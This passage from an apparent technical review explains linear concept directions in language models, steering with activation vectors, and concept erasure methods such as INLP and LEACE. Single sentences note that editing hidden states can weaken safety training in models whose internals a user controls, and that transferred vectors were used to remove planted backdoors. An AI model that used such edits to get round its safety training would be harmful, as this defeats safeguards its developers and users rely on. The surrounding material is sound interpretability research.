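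In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between two random directions would be more than six standard deviations from zero. Parallel offsets are therefore less likely to occur by chance in high dimensions, although a tester must still rule out that the words merely come from two different regions of the space. This is why the exceptions in Park and colleagues' results are informative. English-to-French had a high causal inner product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, which also involve French, but one close to zero with German-to-Spanish.

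Near-perpendicular directions may also be useful to a model. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features a layer can store as directions can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. Their construction uses random, nearly perpendicular directions. So right angles between directions don't show that the directions represent real concepts, but a model with far more concepts than dimensions would probably need directions that are nearly perpendicular.

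### Why training could produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* why next-word prediction should lead to shared directions. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these and leaves others open, as when "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to someone royal but leaves the person's gender open.

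Jiang and colleagues' first result resembles the ratio condition for word vectors. If the odds of male against female are the same in every context that doesn't specify gender, all gender offsets are parallel, at least in the part of the space that those contexts span. They call this condition stringent, and real text often fails to meet it, since a sentence about a general and one about a nurse can both leave gender unspecified and still suggest different odds.

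The second result holds even without equal odds. Once a text has established that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be close to zero, and once it has established that the ruler is a man, the probability of "queen" should be too. Training can push these probabilities closer and closer to zero by lengthening the offset from king to queen. If the vectors for the "woman" and "man" contexts stay fixed, one direction separates them by the widest margin, and gradient descent gradually turns the offset towards it. The same two contexts shape the offsets for man and woman, actor and actress, and every other such pair, so in the limit all the offsets point the same way.

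The proof covers a simplified part of training, in which a lookup table replaces the transformer, and assumes that a word exists for every combination of concepts. Because the proof leaves out the transformer, it supports Jiang and colleagues' view that linearity comes more from the training objective than from the architecture.

Park and colleagues' theorems and these results both concern the vectors that enter the final softmax, but experiments tend to find the clearest linearity in earlier layers. According to the survey, probes and interventions for sentiment and political perspective work best in middle layers. In one 28-layer model, they worked best at layer 15 for a set of traits that included refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Until someone solves it, neither a proof about the last layer nor the causal inner product, which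 comes from the output vectors, can justify a direction found at layer 15.

### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

The ordinary dot product has no special status in Park and colleagues' theory because the model's predictions don't depend on it. Multiplying all output vectors by an invertible matrix A and all final hidden states by the inverse of A's transpose leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between offsets.

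Yao and colleagues turn this observation into a general test. A researcher states which changes of coordinates count as redescription, then checks whether the claim holds under all of them.

| Quantity | Changes that leave it intact |
|---|---|
| Whether offsets are exactly parallel; how many dimensions a set of them spans | Any invertible linear change, including uneven stretching |
| Cosine between two offsets; whether they are perpendicular | Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling |
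| Length of an offset; strength of an intervention | Rotation and reflection only |

A mean cosine of 0.3 between offsets belongs in the second row, but it is meant to support the idea of a shared direction, which belongs in the first.

Rescaling the embedding space also changes offsets and probes differently. Suppose an offset and a probe's weights are both (1, 1), and the first axis is stretched tenfold. The offset becomes (10, 1), while the probe's weights must become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine between the offset and the weights falls from 1 to about 0.2, but their dot product is still 2, so adding the offset raises the probe's score by the same amount as before. A low cosine between a probe and an intervention vector is therefore weak evidence that they concern different concepts.

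Training produces one particular set of vectors, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between them are facts about that model. But they would attribute those angles only to that training run until someone finds them again in runs with different random starting points.

### Categories as overlapping regions

A direction with a threshold cuts the space in two, and several such cuts can enclose a category. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes that models represent hierarchies this way. Each attribute m has a direction d(m) and a threshold τ(m), and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d(m) ≥ τ(m). For example, a bird might be anything that can fly, has feathers and lays eggs. An eagle must also be able to hunt, so its region lies inside the bird region. Requiring the attributes of two categories together gives the overlap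 of their regions.

This explains how "is a kind of" could have a linear basis even though it largely lacks a constant offset in Nava and Wyart's trees. Strict thresholds would exclude penguins from the birds, so Xiong replaces them with a gradual score between 0 and 1.

Xiong proves that such thresholds always produce a lattice, meaning a consistent ordering of categories in which any two have a largest common subcategory and a smallest common parent. But any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes produces one, even if the attributes are invented, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. The testable prediction is that directions and thresholds in the model recover a table that someone drew up independently.

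Xiong tests this on five areas of WordNet, including animals, food and events, and reports support for the hypothesis. GPT-4o supplied both the attributes and the table, so the test partly measures agreement between two language models. It would also benefit from the controls that Golechha and colleagues used, which were invented categories and untrained vectors.

### Writing the gender claim so that it can fail

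Lee and colleagues propose that every claim about a linear representation name the model, the location inside it, the feature and the data. The claim must also state how to measure errors and how many to tolerate. The model then represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average loss of (Wh + b, correct label) ≤ ε,

where h is the hidden state at that location, the average runs over the named data and ε is the tolerance. A second, separate claim is that the model uses the representation. It holds if a specified change to h produces the corresponding change in the output.

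Whether the weekday circle meets the survey's definition depends on how the feature is specified. If the feature is "which of the seven days", a linear probe with seven outputs gets every day right, so the circle meets the definition even though the survey offers it as a counterexample. The circle fails the definition if the feature is a single number running from Monday to Sunday.

In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 examples in general position. A probe trained on 11 gender pairs will therefore always separate those 22 words, so its accuracy has to be measured on examples it hasn't seen. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also training the same kind of probe on an artificial task, to see how much of a probe's success comes from its own capacity to learn.

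A complete claim about the gender offset could look like the one below. Its limits, including the 5%, are examples, and a tester should set the limits before running any tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b, original weights |
| Location | Last token's hidden state after the final layer, just before the output vectors |
| Feature | Whether the text has described the person to be named next as a man or a woman |
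| Data | Pairs of texts that differ only in words such as "he" and "she", on several subjects, half of them kept for testing |
| Readability | A linear probe misclassifies at most 5% of the unseen texts |
| Use | Adding the gender vector makes the feminine word more likely than the masculine one in at least 90% of unseen "he" texts |
| Side effects | The log-odds between lower and upper case, and between English and French, move by less than a tenth as much |
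| Controls | Shuffled word pairs and random vectors of the same length don't pass |

Park and colleagues' evidence on gender covers less of this list than the phrase "gender is linear" suggests. They showed that 11 word pairs share a direction among the output vectors, and that the matching vector moves the model from "king" towards "queen" in prompts mostly about monarchs. Their test on running text concerned languages, so whether gender meets the readability criterion is still open.

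A result for a different feature would not fill that gap. Adly Templeton and colleagues found a direction for gender bias in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. This direction differs from the king and queen direction in model, layer, feature and data, so either claim could be wrong without affecting the other.

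## Steering a model with a concept vector and judging the result

To find out whether a model uses a concept direction, a tester has to move hidden states along it and see what changes in the output. The usual method is to choose a layer and, while the model writes, replace every hidden state h there with

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A positive α brings more of the concept into the text, and a negative α suppresses it. The model's weights don't change, so setting α to 0 restores the original behaviour.

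Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as activation addition, taking v from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Lee and colleagues report in their survey that it turned negative text positive and made text less toxic, in models that include GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. Contrastive activation addition, by Nina Panickssery and colleagues, averages this difference over many pairs of examples instead of using one pair. Most later methods keep the formula and look for a better v.

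### What carries over from word offsets

The king and queen sum has the same form, with king as h, the gender offset as v and α equal to 1. In both cases, one constant vector is supposed to work for many different inputs.

After the program adds v to a hidden state, the later layers process the result, and they can amplify the change, partly undo it or be unaffected by it. Word-vector arithmetic has no such step, because the program only looks up the word nearest to the result. The program also adds v at every token, and each word the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next. A slight push towards gloomy wording can therefore grow over a paragraph, because gloomy sentences tend to lead to more gloomy sentences.

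Steering has no single right answer to check against, unlike the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen". There are countless ways to make a text about trains sound more anxious, so someone has to judge the result. The steering strength α has no natural value, so it has to be chosen by experiment.

### Contrasting examples

In a toy model, the first number of a hidden state stands for anxiety and the second for formality. Two anxious texts give the states (2, 1) and (3, 1), and two calm ones give (0, 1) and (1, 0). The averages are (2.5, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is v = (2, 0.5).

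Adding half of v to the state (1, 2) gives (2, 2.25). Anxiety rises by 1, as intended, but formality also rises by 0.25, because one of the calm texts was informal. A larger collection will average this out if it happened by chance, but not if the calm texts in the collection are generally less formal than the anxious ones. Replacing the informal calm text with a formal one at (1, 1) gives v = (2, 0), which changes only anxiety.

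Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, build their examples from 400 general statements such as "Money can't buy happiness". Each prompt asks the model for its thoughts on one statement, and half of the prompts begin with an instruction, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The effect of the wording that all the prompts share cancels out in the difference between the means of the two halves.

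The vector also captures any other effects the instruction has on the model. The instruction makes the prompt longer and tells the model to play a role, so part of the "fear of marriage" vector may represent role-playing in general. A tester can check this by giving the other half of the prompts an equally long instruction to personify someone without that fear. Using the same statements in both halves would also help, because differences between statements would then cancel exactly instead of only on average.

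In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which automate this work for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the mean hidden states for contrasting examples. A negative α can suppress a trait that a model picked up during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts). Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a trait's strength.

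Later researchers combined such vectors to control several traits at once. They extracted ten vectors, one for each pole of the five dimensions in the Big Five model of personality. Vectors that overlap need retuning when they are added together. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, adding both moves the state by 1.5 along each instead of 1.

### Which token to read

Someone also has to decide which tokens' hidden states to average. This choice can make a steerable concept look hopeless.

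In February 2026, the journal Science published *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues. They extracted vectors for 512 concepts in five classes, among them fears, moods and places. According to UC San Diego's news release, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and applying a vector took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. The vectors also worked in other languages, including Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were easier to steer, but the researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude.

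Davarmanesh, Radhakrishnan and colleagues revisited a benchmark of 512 concepts, using Llama 3.1 8B. The model's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's reply. The earlier work had always taken the model's activations from the third token. When the researchers changed only which token they used, the share of concepts they could steer changed greatly.

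| Token read | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

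Steering worked for three quarters of the fears with the opening marker, but for almost none with the closing marker. For moods, the closing marker worked better.

Four tokens and 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, or about 18 billion billion, which is too many to try. At each layer, the method in the last row picks the token that attends most strongly to the added instruction, on the assumption that this token contains the most information about the concept. This worked better than picking the token whose hidden states differ most between the two sets of prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues suspect that such differences can also come from things unrelated to the concept, such as the tokens' positions.

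Using the best fixed token for each class would give an average success rate of 73.5%. Most of the gap between that and 78.2% comes from the experts, where choosing a token separately for each layer raised the success rate by 24 points.

Attention also helps account for the instruction affecting some prompts more than others. Davarmanesh and colleagues label each prompt with the chosen token's attention to the instruction, rather than with 1 or 0, so a prompt that the instruction barely affected counts as a weak example. With these graded labels and a better choice of layers, they could steer about 95% of the concepts.

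### Other ways to find the vector

The difference of means is the simplest of several methods. Each fails in its own way.

| Source of the vector | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of prompts | Two prompts | Every other difference between the two prompts is in the vector |
| Difference of means | Many contrasting examples | Differences that most examples share remain |
| Weights of a linear probe | The same examples, plus training | The weights may include directions that only cancel noise |
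| Feature of a sparse autoencoder | A trained autoencoder and a correct label for the feature | The concept may have no feature of its own |

The weights of a good probe can make a bad steering vector. Suppose two texts without a concept give the states (0, 0) and (3, 3), and two texts with it give (1, 0) and (4, 3). The concept adds 1 to the first number, and something unrelated adds 3 to both. The difference of means is (1, 0), which matches the concept's effect. But the first number alone doesn't separate the groups, since it is 0 and 3 without the concept and 1 and 4 with it. A probe needs weights such as (1, −1), which cancel the unrelated change and give 0 for both texts without the concept and 1 for both texts with it. Adding these weights to steer the model would turn (3, 3) into (4, 2), changing the second number even though the concept doesn't affect it.

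The earlier work behind the 512-concept benchmark used a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that learns to predict the label from the hidden state. For each example, it computes the gradient of the prediction, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The steering vector is the direction that best summarises these gradients, the main eigenvector of their average outer product. An eigenvector can point either way, so a tester has to check the labels to see which sign strengthens the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that choosing the token by attention brought similar gains with the difference of means and three other methods. Testers who compare methods using the wrong token may therefore learn little about which is best.

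A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. It can be trained without examples of a particular concept. Adly Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model write about the bridge.

To steer with a feature, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, fix its activation at a chosen value. If z is the feature's current activation, α the chosen value and w the feature's direction, then

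h′ = h + (α − z)w.

This is the steering formula with a strength that depends on the token. If α is 300, the strength is 300 at a token where the feature is inactive, but only 200 where its activation is already 100. The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, so the program adds the reconstruction error back to keep it from also changing the output.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

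Early hidden states hold little besides the word itself, and a vector added near the end has few layers left to act on it. Many experiments steer a few middle layers, others steer nearly all of them, and some try each layer in turn. Davarmanesh and colleagues test whether each layer's attention to the added instruction is higher than chance, and steer only the layers that pass.

Steering strengths from different experiments aren't comparable. Davarmanesh and colleagues describe values between −1 and 1 as typical, while Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575, because their strength sets a feature's activation. The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of the vector v, the length of the hidden states and the number of layers that receive the vector. Dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of the hidden states at that layer gives a more useful figure.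 If v is perpendicular to a hidden state of average length, a ratio of 0.1 turns the state by about 6 degrees and a ratio of 1 turns it by 45 degrees.

If the steering is too strong, the hidden state barely depends on the text. The toy states (1, 2) and (−1, 1) have a cosine of 0.32. Adding ten times v = (2, 0.5) produces (21, 7) and (19, 6), whose cosine is 0.9999. Transformer layers rescale a hidden state before they use it, so the next layer would receive almost the same vector in both cases. This is one reason a heavily steered model repeats itself or stops making sense.

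As in the analogy tests, the tester must choose the settings on different inputs from those used for the final score. A tester who tries six layers at five strengths each has 30 settings to compare. If all 30 are equally good and each score has a random error of about 0.1, the best score will be about 0.2 too high. The tester should therefore use one set of examples to build the vector, a second to choose the settings and a third to measure the final score.

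For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen generated answers to 20 instructions at each of 20 steering strengths. They picked the strength on three quarters of the instructions and scored it on the remaining quarter, rotating which quarter was held out, and repeated this procedure ten times. They also tuned their method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and then tested it on layer 17. Results from a layer not used in tuning are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on a setting that happened to work well.

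### AxBench

Earlier tests of steering often used multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to prefer one answer to another. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 to test steering on longer texts and compare it with prompting and fine-tuning. Each test pairs an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, with a concept the model has to include, such as baseball. GPT-4o then gives the text three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept naturally.

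The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

and it counts as 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent poem that never mentions baseball gets 2, 2 and 0. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. A poem with a forced mention might get 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5. A text that repeats "baseball" a hundred times also scores 0 if the judge finds it neither fluent nor responsive. This prevents a method from making up for damaged text with more of the concept.

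According to the paper's title, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Prompting was the most effective method, ahead of both steering with autoencoder features and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that AxBench was unfair to autoencoders because the features' labels were often poor. A language model had written those labels from texts that activate each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with the topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They measured how often each feature was active in each post to match features to tags. A feature matched a tag well if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They selected the 50 best matches, considering only tags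 with at least 50 posts and only features that passed a test of their influence on the output.

With these labels, steering with features came close to the LoRA result from AxBench and matched it on several forums. It scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating alone, but lower on the overall score. Dropping the test of influence on the output hardly worsened the results, so features that matched a tag in the posts also tended to produce the tag's topic when strengthened.

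The LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used other concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on theirs, which weakens the comparison. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with the features and kept the ones that best matched a tag. Their results therefore show that well-identified features can steer a model, but an engineer who already has a concept in mind may find no suitable feature.

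The automatic judge makes mistakes too. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that matched the label but scored 0 for the concept, which makes the whole score 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some texts more generously than a language model did, although there was no clear sign that the model favoured one steering method over another. Anyone who relies on such a judge should have people rate a sample of the texts, including some that scored 0.

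Jørgensen and Hansen concede that the prompting baseline has an advantage because the model was trained to follow instructions. Prompting is the better choice for an engineer who only wants text about baseball. Steering is easier to justify when a prompt is hard to write or when the goal is to learn what a direction does. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* reports that steering improved some abilities beyond what prompting achieved, and UC San Diego gives translating Python into C++ as an example. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a kind of controlled damage and doubt its value in finished products.

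### Changes outside the target

AxBench would not detect a baseball vector that also made the model flatter its users. *SteeringControl* (2025) was designed to find such side effects. It applies five steering methods to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to change bias, harmful output or hallucination (invented facts), then measures the effect on other behaviours, such as sycophancy and everyday moral judgement. Earlier evaluations often checked for damage only to truthfulness or reasoning.

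Such side effects are likely when the vector is a difference of means. If the honest examples are also more polite, the honesty vector will contain politeness. Even a vector that captures only honesty can have side effects if the model's later layers use the same direction for something else. Testers should therefore also run tasks unrelated to the concept, such as arithmetic and factual questions, at the same strength as the main test. They can compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length, which shows how much damage any push of that size would do.

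Edits to hidden states can also weaken safety training in models whose internals a user controls.

### Behaviours that resist steering

Steering can backfire on some inputs even when its average effect is positive. If the log-odds of the desired answer rise by 1 on seven questions and fall by 0.5 on three, the average is still a rise of 0.55. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such reversals occur, and that steering hardly works at all for some behaviours. Plotting the effect on each input reveals the reversals, as does reporting the share of inputs on which the log-odds fall.

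Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to predict which behaviours would be hard to steer reliably. The study used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has two answers, one that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun built steering vectors by contrastive activation addition and related how well they worked to the geometry of the training examples.

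The first predictor is how well the examples agree on a direction. Each question gives a difference vector, the hidden state for the matching answer minus the hidden state for the non-matching one, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Behaviours were more reliably steerable when the individual differences had higher cosines with the steering vector. For example, if three differences are (2, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), their average is (1, 0). The third difference points the opposite way, and steering may well have the opposite effect on similar inputs.

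Like the average of word offsets, this measure needs a baseline, because even unrelated difference vectors point partly in the direction of their average, especially when there are few of them. A tester should therefore compare behaviours using the same number of examples for each.

The second predictor is how well the steering direction separates the matching answers from the others. Behaviours with better separation were again easier to steer reliably. A standard measure of separation is the discriminability index, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For example, if the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.5, the index is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same distance and a spread of 4, the index is 0.5, and moving a state by 2 units leaves it well within the range of both groups.

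Both checks need only the hidden states, so a tester can run them before generating any text. They don't replace the steering test, because the evidence for them is a correlation in one model with one method, on questions with two answers. A confounded set of examples can also pass both checks. For example, if every anxious example is longer than its calm partner, the differences will agree well and separate cleanly.

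Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with low cosine similarity, but performed about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard with the others. Braun attributes this difficulty to the behaviours themselves, which the model often represents in ways that no single direction can approximate. The weekdays, which lie on a circle, are one example of such a representation.

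Davarmanesh and colleagues' results suggest that poor extraction may explain some of these failures. They made hundreds of apparently unsteerable concepts steerable, still using linear directions, by reading other tokens and choosing other layers. Braun varied the wording but not the extraction method, so some of the 36 behaviours might also respond to a better extraction. However, the two studies measure different things. Getting a model to write like someone with a fear of marriage requires many small changes that all go the same way, while the answer to a two-choice question about a behaviour can depend on the details of the question. Running the attention-guided method on Braun's 36 sets would show how much of the unreliability is due to extraction. Until then, a failed steering test with one token and one layer is weak evidence that the concept has no usable direction.

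### Confounded examples

A direction meant to capture a concept can easily capture some other difference between the prompts used to find it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared prompts that require reasoning with prompts that ask for facts, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 1,024 numbers per hidden state. In the first version, the reasoning prompts were maths problems and the factual prompts were short questions, and prompt length alone told them apart with an AUC of 0.994.

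Nabi then assembled 400 prompts with similar lengths in both groups, which reduced the AUC for length to 0.66. The difference of means separated the new groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, but a simple classifier based on the words in the prompts reached 0.991. The direction might represent reasoning, mathematical vocabulary or both.

Nabi did not steer the model. Steering with this vector might produce text full of numbers and equations without improving the reasoning, and a judge who only looks for signs of reasoning might call that a success. Researchers can check for this problem by running the same simple classifiers on the examples before building the vector. If length or vocabulary alone separates the two groups, the examples need rewriting. For example, both groups could contain maths problems that differ only in whether the solution requires several steps.

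### Using a vector somewhere else

A vector built from short questions may fail in long conversations. Tan and colleagues found that changing the prompt could be enough to weaken a vector's effect. The final test should therefore include the kinds of prompts the model will receive, along with some that nobody considered when writing the examples.

Further training can also leave a vector out of date. Nabi compared the small Qwen model with a publicly released version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. A linear probe trained on the new version still separated the two groups of prompts perfectly. But the new difference of means had an average cosine of only 0.453 with the old one, so a push of length 1 along the old direction would move a state by only about 0.45 along the new one. The old vector might still steer the new version, since Braun's vectors worked about equally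 well despite pointing in different directions, but this would need to be tested. Recomputing the vector after each round of training takes little time.

A steering vector from one model can't be used directly in another, because the two models' hidden states may have different numbers of coordinates, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates don't correspond. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* describes a method that learns a mapping from one model's hidden states to the other's and applies it to the steering vector. The transferred vectors changed the second model's output predictably. One test used them to remove backdoors, which are planted behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The mapping can introduce errors, so a transferred vector's strength should be chosen separately for the new model, and its output checked for damage.

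## Removing a concept from vectors and checking what remains

Researchers can test a concept direction by steering, which adds the direction to the model's activations as it runs, or by removing the direction from the vectors. If gender is encoded in only one direction, no classifier should be able to recover it after that direction is removed.

### Subtracting the gender direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, the paper whose published analogies owed much to the exclusion of input words, Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a repair. They took the differences within ten word pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son, and computed the main direction of those differences, a vector g of length 1. From every word that isn't gendered by definition, they subtracted its projection on g, then scaled the result back to length 1:

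w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|.

In a toy space with g = (1, 0, 0), let nurse be (0.6, 0.8, 0), receptionist (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and captain (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Nurse has a projection of 0.6 on g. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1, 0). The same steps turn receptionist into (0, 0.8, 0.6) and captain into (0, 0, 1). All three now have a projection of 0 on g.

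Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 best she-he analogies to be stereotypes before the repair and 6% after it. Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%.

But nurse is still the nearest neighbour of receptionist in the toy space, with a cosine of 0.8, against 0.6 for captain. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed the same effect in real embeddings. They sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest gender association into two clusters, without giving the program any information about gender. They also trained a non-linear classifier (a support vector machine with a radial kernel) on 1,000 such words and tested it on 4,000 others. They ran both tests on Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and on a version of GloVe trained to keep gender in one coordinate, which the user then deletes.

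| Test | Subtracted direction: before | After | Deleted coordinate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts former gender association | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

"Gender association" here means a word's projection on the he-she direction in the original vectors. Subtraction had set that projection to zero, but the classifier could still predict its original sign from the remaining coordinates.

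Recovering gender from a vector after removal isn't always a sign that the removal failed. Nurse and caregiver, for example, may belong close together because both are about care. Bolukbasi and colleagues had described such "indirect bias" and noted how hard it is to tell from legitimate similarity. Even if the similarity is legitimate, it carries a risk that worries Gonen and Goldberg, which is that a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from these neighbouring words alone.

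### Removing whatever a probe finds

Instead of choosing the direction by hand, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a classifier find it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project every vector onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so that the classifier gives all of them the same score.
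3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common class.

After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which Gonen and Goldberg had used, scored at chance. With only that test, Ravfogel and colleagues might have concluded that non-linear classifiers couldn't recover gender either.

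Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten learned directions with the difference vectors of ten hand-picked word pairs. Removing the learned directions cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4%, while removing the hand-picked ones cut it only to 80.7%. From this and the number of removal rounds needed, they concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

However, the number of INLP rounds is a poor measure of how many directions encode a concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection along the difference of means. This projection also disturbed the other words less than INLP did after 35 rounds.

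The four texts used earlier to compare probes with steering vectors show why INLP removes too much information. Their states are (0, 0) and (3, 3) without the concept, and (1, 0) and (4, 3) with it. Projecting out the probe's weights, (1, −1), moves the two texts with the concept to (0.5, 0.5) and (3.5, 3.5). The class averages still differ, so INLP runs a second round, which removes the direction (1, 1) and leaves every text at (0, 0).

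### Making the averages equal with the smallest change

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, start from a theorem. A linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept exactly when all classes have the same average vector. The best eraser is then the one that equalises the averages and changes the vectors least. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes it in one pass:

1. Subtract the overall average μ and rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions ("whitening").
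2. Find the part of each vector that lies in the directions correlated with the concept.
3. Undo the rescaling of that part and subtract it from the original vector.

For a concept with two values, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference of means and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors, assumed invertible. The fraction estimates how much of δ a vector contains, taking into account which coordinates vary together. In the example it equals the first number minus the second, minus 0.5. The text at (4, 3) therefore contains half of δ = (1, 0) and moves to (3.5, 3).

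| Text | Original | INLP, two rounds | Difference of means projected out | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Without the concept | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| With the concept | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| With the concept | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (3.5, 3) |
| Average squared change | | 11 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The fourth column sets the first number to its average, 2. This also removes all the other information in the first number, while LEACE keeps the variation that the two numbers share.

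LEACE can hide any yes-or-no label from linear classifiers by removing one direction, even a label assigned by coin toss, because two classes always have a single difference of means. Its success therefore isn't evidence that the vectors encoded the concept as a single direction. Testing how well nonlinear classifiers can still predict the label is more informative.

### What the guarantee covers

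LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit it, no predictor of the form b + Wx, where x is the vector, achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, provided the loss is convex. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of its values at those two predictions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes, is convex.

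A nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept perfectly after LEACE, as an example with four points shows. Class A contains (0, 1) and (0, −1), and class B contains (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both classes average to (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the points unchanged. A constant prediction of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.693. If a linear probe uses the first coordinate as the log-odds of B, its loss falls on (1, 0) but rises more on (−1, 0), which raises the average to 0.753. No other weights beat the constant prediction, for the same reason. The square of the first coordinate still separates the classes perfectly, because it is 0 for both points in A and 1 for both points in B.

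A language model could easily do this with two neurons in a feed-forward network. One neuron outputs the positive part of the first coordinate, and the other outputs the positive part of that coordinate's negative. Their sum is the coordinate's absolute value, which is also 0 for A and 1 for B. So after an eraser is applied to one layer, the next layer can make the concept linearly readable again.

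Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee has limits:

- It doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. Among the four points, the rule "B if the first coordinate exceeds 0.5" gets three right.
- It doesn't cover every ranking. If a linear score is 0, 0 and 0 for one class and 1, 1 and −2 for the other, the averages are equal but the AUC is 0.67.
- It doesn't extend automatically to new data. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that estimation error leaves a difference between the class averages, which shrinks as the fitting sample grows relative to the number of dimensions.

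He and colleagues warn that a common check, the AUC of a logistic probe on the fitting data, doesn't measure leakage on new data. After LEACE, a fully trained probe gives every example in the fitting data the same score, so its AUC there is exactly 0.5 by construction. Reporting that AUC only confirms that the code ran correctly.

### Erasure inside language models

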